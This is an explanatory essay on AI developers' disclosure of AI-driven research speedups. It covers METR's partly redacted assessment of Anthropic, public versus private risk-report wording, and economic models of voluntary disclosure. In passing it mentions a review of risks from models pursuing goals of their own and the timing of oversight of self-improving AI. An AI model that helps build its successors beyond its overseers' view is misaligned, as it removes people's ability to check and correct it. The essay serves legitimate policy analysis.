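# Why AI developers and governments may hide how fast AI is speeding up AI research

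## What a research speedup is, and who could be told about it

An AI model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers until the program does well on a very large set of examples. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general models. Their engineers and scientists have used AI models in that work, at first to write snippets of code and more recently to do whole tasks. A research speedup is how many times faster a developer (a company that trains such models) improves its AI when AI does part of the research than it would without that help. At 2x, a developer makes a year's progress in six months.

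Outsiders cannot directly observe a research speedup. Developers often use new models internally before releasing them, and what the public knows about their effect on research depends almost entirely on what developers choose to publish. This was a main finding of *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A developer can therefore decide whether to reveal a speedup, how much of it to reveal, and to whom.

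### How AI helps to build AI

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four kinds of work: choosing ideas, designing experiments (including writing code and collecting data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. AI has progressed furthest in coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay that includes internal data, describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, access to the machines and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have taken two to three days.

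In experiments, the gains are large when a person has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns against reading the 52x as a speedup of real training, since the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code has.

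AI also produces training material for later models. One participant in the Georgetown workshop, an employee of a leading developer, used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward), far more than he could have built alone. Toner and colleagues describe models that grade other models' answers and filter training data at massive scale, jobs that once needed human judgement.

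The evidence is thinnest for the choice of what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path, showed its models the work up to that point, and had a separate Claude judge whether the model or the human proposed the better next step. Mythos Preview won 64% of these comparisons, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the human had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, where the human's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

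Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the engineering and experiments that produce new AI systems. Chan and colleagues include everything from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage. Recursive self-improvement is a narrower idea. In the loose sense, it is a loop in which each AI system helps to build a more capable successor, and this already happens with people involved. In the strict sense, no human takes part. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says that it has not built one.

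The strict sense dates back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than a human would set off an "intelligence explosion". It is unsettled whether present practice leads there. The Georgetown participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very high automation or a plateau well short of it. The difference between the two senses matters for secrecy because a developer can truthfully say it has not reached recursive self-improvement while working at a speedup of 2x or more.

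### What 2x means

A 2x speedup does not make the resulting model twice as good, and it is much harder to reach than the individual gains above suggest. Suppose an improvement used to take a developer twelve months, with seven spent writing and debugging code and five spent choosing what to try, waiting for computers and checking results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the work takes 0.7 + 5 = 5.7 months, a speedup of 12 ÷ 5.7, or about 2.1x. Even if the coding took no time, the speedup would be only 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4x.

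In computer science, Amdahl's law is the principle that the parts of a process that have not become faster limit how much faster the whole can get. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review of code became a bottleneck once the company was producing much more of it.

Anthropic's own figures also get smaller the closer they come to measuring how fast its models improve. In the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 the median guess among 130 research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thinks the truth was somewhat lower. Its published estimates of the speedup in model progress itself are far smaller. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards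 Potential RSI in 2027*, cites at least 1.5x from the system card of Claude Opus 5.5 (a system card is the technical document that a developer issues with a model) and about 1.7x from the later card for Haiku 5.5.

Even these last figures are not quite research speedups, which include only AI's contribution to a developer's pace. That pace can also rise because the developer has bought more computers or had better ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post on how its own staff use AI, reports that its researchers ran more experiments each in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. The company's computing power also grew significantly over that period, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from AI.

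### The fact, the size and the cause

A developer with a speedup can disclose that the speedup exists (the fact), how large it is (the size), and which methods produce it (the cause). Each can become known without the next.

Some AI developers now say publicly that AI is speeding up their research. OpenAI writes that AI agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but the same post gives no multiple for research progress as a whole. Anthropic has gone further by giving multiples in its system cards, but it has not disclosed exactly what drives the speedup. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that in November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, put the company's pace at around twice that of a year earlier. Anthropic's co-founder Sam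 McCandlish replied that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly by how much. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carried, he defended withholding the exact cause because it was commercially sensitive and he feared that disclosing it would give others a roadmap for going faster.

Much of the dispute over secrecy depends on whether people mean the size of a speedup or its cause. Someone who wants "transparency" may want only the size published, and someone who warns against handing secrets to rivals may be thinking only of the cause. Those positions are compatible unless publishing the size is itself dangerous, and there is an argument that it is. A rival that learns only the size doesn't learn how to go faster, as it would from the cause, but it does gain a reason to look for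 a way.

The three are also harder to separate in practice. A series of dated sizes can reveal part of the cause. If a developer's speedup jumps in the month after its staff receive a particular internal model, a competitor can infer that the model probably caused it. The cause can also be described in more or less detail. Saying that the gain comes from AI and not from extra computers doesn't help anyone copy it, but a working description of a training method is an algorithmic secret, knowledge that would let another developer make the same progress with less work.

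### The audiences

Six groups have a use for the knowledge.

- The public, including voters and journalists, could press for rules or for a slower pace before the next models arrive.
- Investors could put a higher value on the company, or a lower one if they expected the speed to bring accidents or regulation.
- Recruits could pick the employer whose tools let them do the most, or judge how long their own skills will stay in demand.
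- Rival developers could copy the method if they learned the cause, and could spend more or take less care if they learned only the size.
- The developer's own government could inspect, regulate, buy or classify the work, and prepare for what the next models will do.
- Foreign governments could speed up their own programmes, direct spies at the company, or propose a joint slowdown.

Telling one of these groups often means telling several. When Alphabet, Google's parent company, presented its results for the last quarter of 2025, its finance chief Anat Ashkenazi told investors that AI agents produced nearly 50% of the company's code. Newspapers, including Greece's ΤΑ ΝΕΑ in *Alphabet* (2026), printed the figure, so competitors could read it too.

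Chan and colleagues accept that commercial sensitivity or individuals' privacy may justify giving some figures only to outside auditors or key officials. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with the results combined across the industry. Officials who received combined figures would learn roughly how fast the industry was moving without learning which company was ahead. Under confidential reporting, the government could know about a speedup that the public did not, so a claim that a speedup is hidden needs to specify from whom.

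### What developers have published

Developers have published a good deal, mostly in 2026. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* reports Google's figures for code, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the index Anthropic introduced in September 2026 to measure the share of its AI research that Claude "leads".

| Developer | What it measures | Latest figure | Earlier figure | Source |
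|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Share of new code that AI generates and engineers then review | 75% (April 2026) | 25% (October 2024) | The Decoder |
| Anthropic | Share of code merged into its codebase that Claude wrote | Over 80% (May 2026) | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Share of its AI research work that Claude "leads" | 26% (August 2026) | Under 1% (February 2026) | Mint |
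| Anthropic | Pace of model improvement compared with its earlier pace | About 1.7x (Haiku 5.5 system card) | At least 1.5x (Opus 5.5 system card) | thezvi |
| OpenAI | Whether it has an "automated research intern" | Reached, by its own measurements (September 2026) | Goal announced in autumn 2025 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Days of agent work per day of human work in its research organisation | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) | Below 1 (before June 2026) | OpenAI |

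Each company defines its own measure, so the rows can't be compared. Google's 75% covers new code across the whole company, including its search engine, browser and advertising business, so it is weak evidence about AI research in particular. The company's more recent figure has the same limit, because it measures a gain in product engineering. On Alphabet's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that teams in Chrome, Ads and Search had shipped 35% more code with 30% fewer errors by using the Gemini 4 Argon model, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

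Estimates of how much of Anthropic's code AI writes depend on what counts as code, so different figures can all be true. The figure of over 80% covers lines merged to production. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ reported that engineers there spoke of nearly 100%.

The index is closer to the subject, because it covers research tasks and not just lines of code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below the top, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least the level below that, where AI does large portions under close human direction, and none had reached full autonomy. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal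 records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic's models thus graded their own share of the company's work, and no outsider can check the 26% without the records. The rise from under 1% in six months is probably more reliable than the 26% figure itself, if the graders applied the scale in the same way throughout.

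OpenAI made a different type of claim. It defined a milestone and then declared that it had reached it. By "research intern" it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The qualifier "under human direction" matters because, over the six months before the post, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents produced. OpenAI also cautions that research as a whole will probably not advance as fast as its usage figures. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but the post doesn't give a threshold for it.

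Of the six rows, only the multiples in Anthropic's system cards are direct evidence of the size of a speedup. The others are evidence, in some cases strong, that there is a speedup, but none shows what caused it. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want more disclosure of this kind. OpenAI argues that developers should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, though it intends to balance its own openness against protecting security and proprietary information. According to the Boston 25 News article *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, Anthropic has urged other developers to publish similar numbers regularly, using a public method, so that people could compare them over time and perhaps between companies. On 5 November 2026 McCandlish promised a further report within weeks, with Anthropic's own analysis of how fast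 its AI is progressing.

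## What an outside evaluator found at Anthropic, and what was removed from its report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to. METR called its access to the company's internal data unprecedented. Anthropic had the right to remove passages before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

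METR had already reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, in which the company made its case about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic concluded that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed but found the evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR designed its autumn assessment to measure that kind of speedup.

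### What METR could see

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

According to the summary of METR's access that thezvi reproduces, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks. It also saw internal surveys and data on the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods over the years, the computing power used in each area of training, headcount, the volume of code, and spending on AI agents. It held about fifteen interviews. Two Anthropic researchers, who METR believed knew more than anyone else about measuring the speedup there, met its staff frequently and collected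 data for them. HeadTopics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers* quotes METR acknowledging that the company shared more than the two sides had first agreed.

METR's interviews with Anthropic staff excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic declined to share relevant information. METR also neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR's findings therefore rest on Anthropic's records and what its staff said.

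The data on unreleased models made a large difference. Anthropic had finished training three of them since the summer, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* dates them to July, August to September, and September to October. METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the day most Anthropic employees got access. According to thezvi, the newer internal models make it hard to argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no change in the underlying rate, as someone who looked only at released models could.

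Well-informed outsiders had expected less. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026.

### How METR reached "about twice"

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which METR sums up as roughly two years of historical progress in one.

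The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. When METR varied its assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

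METR also got a lower figure, 1.4x, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, so part of the later rise would be catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading. The published evidence does not show which is right.

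The overall judgement went beyond the index. Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was likely improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though some members disagreed. Those who reached this conclusion would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. The judgement covers only "well-specified tasks", which NDTV explains as tasks that software or a language model can grade. Progress may have sped up less on messier work, where correct answers are hard to define.

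A reader who has only the published figures can reasonably accept that progress at Anthropic has accelerated but doubt that it has doubled. METR is more confident of the doubling, partly because it has seen evidence that the reader cannot.

### How much of the gain comes from AI

METR says it is confident that the faster pace did not come from quicker growth in Anthropic's training compute. It thinks other non-AI factors probably played a large role in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

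That guess allows a rough estimate of the research speedup, which counts only AI's contribution. If the pace went from 1x to 2x and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have brought it to about 1.8x. The same calculation gives roughly 1.2x at the low end of METR's range and 2.6x at the high end.

The 80% is the hardest number in the assessment to check. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR's reasons for its view were redacted. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version.

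So far AI mainly speeds up work that people direct. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. METR understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs of this. METR also saw no evidence that a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or of computers for experiments, would stop the acceleration within twelve months. It was not confident about this, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that view.

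### The staff who felt twelve times faster

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees voted with emoji on how much faster AI made them at their own work. Their average answer for the most capable internal model in October was about 12x, roughly double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Researchers outside Anthropic had doubted much smaller numbers. When the company published its staff's estimate of about 4x for Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, taken literally, the claim meant Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to trade them for technical employees who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post described this as very unlikely. METR's objections to the February survey apply at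 least as strongly to emoji polls, particularly its point that people find it hard to estimate their own speedup.

Cotra argues that 12x is nevertheless about what one should expect if progress as a whole has doubled. Her argument has three steps.

1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on the quality of the methods. If the growth of compute stays the same and total progress doubles, methods must improve by more than double. Suppose the two used to contribute equally, one unit a year each. Doubling the total from two units to four, with compute still adding one, requires three units from methods, a 3x acceleration. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, the same sum gives 2.5x. Cotra allows a range of 2x to 3x, because AI's share of the gain is uncertain.
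2. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so their labour is only one input to better methods. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, which makes progress proportional to the square root of labour when compute is fixed. A gain of 2x to 3x in methods then takes a gain of 4x to 9x in labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra arrives at around 10x, and calls the figure very uncertain.

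The result depends mostly on the second step. If labour matters more than computers, the square root is the wrong rule and the necessary gain is well below 9x. The close match between 10x and 12x is therefore weak support for either number. The argument does show that individuals can gain a great deal while the company gains only modestly, as the bottleneck arithmetic for 2x also shows.

### What Anthropic removed

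Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It disclosed both. METR reports that it could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, and that Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

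METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. The public version includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR says that this table and descriptions in the text cover every redaction that mattered for its conclusions. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret. The public version also gives only a summary of the list of data that METR had seen.

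The accounts of the public version show how the cuts fell on each part of the argument.

| Part of the argument | What the public can read | What Anthropic removed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement | About 2x, and 1.9x on the benchmark index with its interval | A wide range of other evidence for the acceleration | Cotra |
| AI's share | A guess of about 80% | The reasons for it | Cotra |
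| Bottlenecks | METR saw none likely to bite within twelve months | The analysis of individual bottlenecks | thezvi |
| METR's access | A summary list | The detailed description | thezvi |

Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's and Anthropic's researchers were themselves unsure how to combine it. In the German version of the text reposted in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concludes that the public therefore cannot weigh the evidence for itself. METR also said on X that people must rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

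Anthropic does not redact every outside review. Two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had assessed the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause harm by pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic had wider powers over that review, including a veto on publication, but removed nothing. However, the three METR reviewers had worked only from the company's internal Risk Report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They had much less secret material to reveal, and they were not assessing how fast Anthropic's research was moving. The comparison suggests that evaluators with deeper access may face heavier redaction because they see more that the company wants to protect.

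### The public and private Risk Reports

Anthropic's next Risk Report, of August 2026, has a public and a private version, and METR read both. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated the claim on 14 August to its readers, many of them investors.

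Brinsa quotes the private wording, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using numbers in the private version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

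The two versions are consistent, since the best guess in both was under two. But the public version left out how close the estimate was to two, and that the company thought it might be wrong. The numbers are so uncertain that the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical meaning. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

The difference matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do, uses the factor of 2 in its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 edition, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the acceleration plausibly comes from AI and not from extra computers or other inputs. Readers who knew the policy would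 have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that Anthropic had not reached the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the longer assessment, was less sure. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models as of 15 July, the last date the Risk Report covers, was low. But it thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

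In the same week, Anthropic warned investors in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra argued that, on METR's evidence, it already had. Her argument depends on whether METR's baseline, Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025, matches the policy's baseline, the company's fastest sustained pace before AI helped. METR considers it possible that this period was slow for Anthropic, in which case doubling its pace may not double the policy's baseline. But AI was already writing some code by 2025, so METR's baseline may include a little of its help, which would make METR's estimate of the speedup too low.

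METR's review appeared almost four months after the date it concerned. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in that time. Brinsa argues that once models help build their successors, oversight has to happen during the delay before disclosure, so the delay can't be treated as a communications matter. Outside review could have started sooner. thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, had the power to request an external review and had not used it.

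### Anthropic's defence and the replies

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, responded on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions were extensive and made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on grounds of commercial sensitivity and the risk of giving rivals a roadmap, which he said would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. He called this a tradeoff that the company was still assessing.

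The first reason is commercial, and the second assumes that disclosing methods feeds a race. Both are reasons to withhold the cause of a speedup, and they fit the deleted passages on training methods well, since a rival could use those. They are less convincing as reasons to withhold the size of the speedup. According to NDTV, the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration, and the August wording concerned only whether the speedup had reached a factor of 2. Anthropic may have had good reason for some of those cuts, because estimates tied to dates can reveal part of the cause, but it is hard to see how that applies to a sentence about the factor of 2.

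METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it. The article that HeadTopics carried praised the company for opening its records when it had no obligation to, but questioned how much the public knows about the pace and risks of AI development. In thezvi's reading, METR was implying that it had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. He would have preferred fewer cuts, but accepted them as necessary to get an assessment. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

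Congress could then check METR's judgement without giving the details to competitors, if the documents did not leak. A subpoena would probably also make other developers warier of letting evaluators in, because Anthropic gave METR this access voluntarily and on the understanding that it could control what became public.

McCandlish promised that the analysis would include where Anthropic stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, along with new safety and security measures. The company could use it to state publicly whether it thinks it has crossed the threshold. Press coverage in the days after his post gave no sign that the analysis had been published.

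## The commercial case for silence

Anthropic defended its redactions partly on commercial grounds. Those grounds explain secrecy about methods better than secrecy about the size of a speedup, because investors would probably pay more for a developer whose research is moving fast and may assume the worst of one that won't give a figure. Since about 1980, economists have studied when firms release information they are not required to publish, which they call voluntary disclosure. They first proved that firms do not benefit from withholding such information, then worked out the conditions under which that result does not hold.

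### Why silence should fail

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom considered a salesman who knows more about his product than the buyer does. The salesman can hide any of his data but cannot misreport it. His commission rises with the amount he sells, and the buyer knows this. Milgrom proved that the salesman will reveal everything relevant to the purchase. He noted that the economist Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument.

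Economists call this result unravelling. For example, suppose there are many AI developers, and each knows the value of its own research speedup, v, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0, the least investors think possible, and 1, the most. Investors pay v for a developer that publishes its figure. For a developer that stays silent, they pay the average value of all the silent ones.

If everyone starts out silent, investors value each developer at 0.5. Those above 0.5 gain by publishing, so they do. The silent developers are now all below 0.5 and worth 0.25 on average, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 gain by publishing too. The average then falls to 0.125, and so on. After ten rounds, only developers below 0.001 are still silent, and they gain almost nothing from it.

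Milgrom's proof works without the rounds. A salesman can always prove the exact quality of his product, so he never has to accept a valuation below the truth. The buyer's estimates must also be right on average. If no product is undervalued, none can be overvalued either, because that would push the average estimate above the truth, so the buyer must be right in every case.

The proof requires that the buyer knows the seller has the information, that disclosure is free, and that everyone agrees on which news is good. It also requires that the buyer can check what the seller reports. Milgrom admitted that his model takes this last condition to an extreme, because his buyer can verify both the product data and the seller's claim to have reported everything he knows.

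Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then shows the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Developers' published figures on how AI helps their research look rather similar, since each company has chosen its own measure.

### When disclosure has a cost

Firms keep a lot of information private. Robert Verrecchia gave one of the two standard explanations in 1983 and later surveyed the field in *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001). Disclosure can cost a firm money because competitors use what they learn, a loss economists call a proprietary cost. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure lowers the present value of the firm's cash flows. By this definition, the size of a speedup in AI research is proprietary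 if publishing it leads rivals to spend more or regulators to step in, even if nobody learns how to copy it.

Suppose that publishing costs each developer in the illustration 0.2, so a developer worth v now receives v − 0.2 if it publishes. If all developers below some threshold t stay silent, investors value them at their average, t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so t − 0.2 = t/2, which gives t = 0.4. Developers worth less than 0.4 therefore stay silent, and investors value them at 0.2. A developer worth 0.3, for example, would receive only 0.1 by publishing, compared with 0.2 by staying silent.

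The investors in this example know that silent developers are worse than average and price them accordingly. Some developers still stay silent because the penalty for silence is smaller than the cost of disclosure. The threshold is twice the cost, so a cost of 0.5 or more would keep everyone silent. Verrecchia's model concerns a firm with private information about next year's demand for its product. The formula for the threshold is more complicated there, but the threshold also rises with the cost, and the firm reveals everything when the cost is zero.

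Proprietary costs can also explain delay. Verrecchia suggested that these costs fade with time, which would lead firms to hold back news and release it later. If the cost of publishing fell from 0.2 to 0.05 over a year, the threshold for publishing would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, so a developer with news valued at 0.3 would stay silent at first and publish later. Similarly, the speedup from a model that staff used a year ago is probably safer to publish than the speedup from the current one.

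Voluntary disclosure also leaves developers worse off on average. Before they learn their own values, developers in the illustration expect to be worth 0.5 on average. If each later decides for itself whether to publish, 60% of them pay 0.2, and the average falls to 0.38. They would have done better to commit in advance to saying nothing. Verrecchia found that, in much of the literature, firms often gain by fixing a policy before they know the news. He thought the usual explanation for why they don't, that they have no way to bind themselves, was true but convenient. The same arithmetic helps explain why developers might resist compulsory disclosure, which would make all of them pay and lower the average to 0.3. However, the calculation leaves out anything that rivals or the public gain from the information, so it can't settle whether a disclosure law would be worthwhile.

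### Doubt about whether the firm knows anything

Firms sometimes stay silent even when disclosure has no proprietary cost. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as annual earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's later earnings. In his explanation, investors can't be sure that a manager has any information, so a manager who withholds bad news can be mistaken for one who has no news.

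In the illustration, suppose that publishing is free but each developer has only a 75% chance of having measured its speedup. Investors can't tell whether a silent developer has a poor figure or none. The threshold for publishing is now 1/3. Out of every 100 developers, 25 have no figure and are worth 0.5 on average. Another 25 have a figure below 1/3 and are worth 1/6 on average. The average over all 50 silent developers is 1/3, so a developer with a figure of exactly 1/3 gains nothing by publishing it.

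A little doubt goes a long way. If 99% of developers have a figure and investors know this, the threshold is still about 0.09.

AI's effect on research speed is hard to measure, even for the developers themselves. Anthropic's staff could not agree on how much of the company's acceleration came from AI. A developer that had never published a figure could therefore credibly say that it had no reliable estimate.

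That excuse gets weaker as developers measure more. Once a company publishes an index of AI's role in its research, outsiders will assume that it knows the next value too. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* uses a model to show that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to find out whether a firm has received information. An outside evaluation has a similar effect even when most of its evidence is secret. Since METR's report, for example, investors have known that Anthropic holds detailed data on its own pace.

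Leaks also push firms towards disclosure. Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider (2022) describe managers who reveal private information to pre-empt a leak. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, found that public information can increase voluntary disclosure. On the day METR published its report, Sam McCandlish promised an analysis by Anthropic. That fits the finding, though a single case can't show that METR's report prompted the promise.

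### When only a large speedup is costly to reveal

In the examples so far, the silent developers are either slow or don't know their own speedup. Neither example explains why a developer would hide a speedup because it is large. For a developer to do that, disclosure has to do it more harm as the speedup grows. This is reasonable if a modest figure provokes no one but a very large one alarms rivals or brings in regulators. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) studies a related case, in which firms with a greater information advantage over investors also face greater costs of disclosure.

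Suppose publishing is free for developers up to 0.7 and costs 0.6 above that. Even the fastest developer, at 1, would then receive only 0.4 by publishing. Developers between about 0.47 and 0.7 publish, as before, and the rest stay silent. The average value of the silent group is also about 0.47, so a developer at the lower threshold is indifferent between publishing and staying silent.

Investors can now infer very little about a developer's speed from its silence. About 61% of the silent developers are slow, with an average value of 0.24. The other 39% are the fastest in the industry, with an average value of 0.85. Investors pay 0.47 for a developer in either group. The slow developers benefit because investors can't distinguish them from the fast ones, and the fast ones accept the low price because disclosing their speed would leave them worse off.

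| Invented case | Who stays silent | What investors pay for a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is free and every developer has a figure | Almost nobody | 0 |
| Disclosure costs 0.2 | Developers below 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Disclosure is free and 75% of developers have a figure | Developers with a figure below 1/3, and those with none | 1/3 |
| Disclosure is free up to 0.7 and costs 0.6 above it | Developers below 0.47 and all those above 0.7 | 0.47 |

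In the last case, the same numbers also allow an outcome in which every developer publishes. If investors believed that silent developers were worth nothing, a developer at 0.9 would publish, because it would still receive 0.3 after paying the cost. Its decision would then justify the investors' belief. An industry that starts from general silence ends up with the outcome in the table, but one that starts from general openness can stay open. Because expectations matter as well as costs, a rule or custom that made silence suspicious could change the behaviour of fast developers without lowering their cost of disclosure.

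A sudden jump in cost at a certain speed is plausible, because any rule that imposes duties above a fixed threshold creates one. Anthropic's policy, for example, refers to progress at twice the earlier rate. A company near such a threshold has a commercial reason to be vague about which side it is on. This does not show that the reason influenced what Anthropic wrote in August.

### Investors and rivals read the same announcement

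The example above takes the cost of disclosure as given, but that cost depends on what rivals do with the information, and rivals can also draw conclusions from silence. Models in which both investors and rivals are watching include both effects. *Voluntary disclosure with a strategic opponent* (Wagenhofer, 1990) analyses a firm that wants a high price from investors but faces an opponent, such as a competitor, that may act on what it learns. Verrecchia describes a similar case in which two firms make the same product and one of them knows how strong demand will be. If that firm announces that demand will be strong, its share price rises, but its rival produces more and takes part of the revenue.

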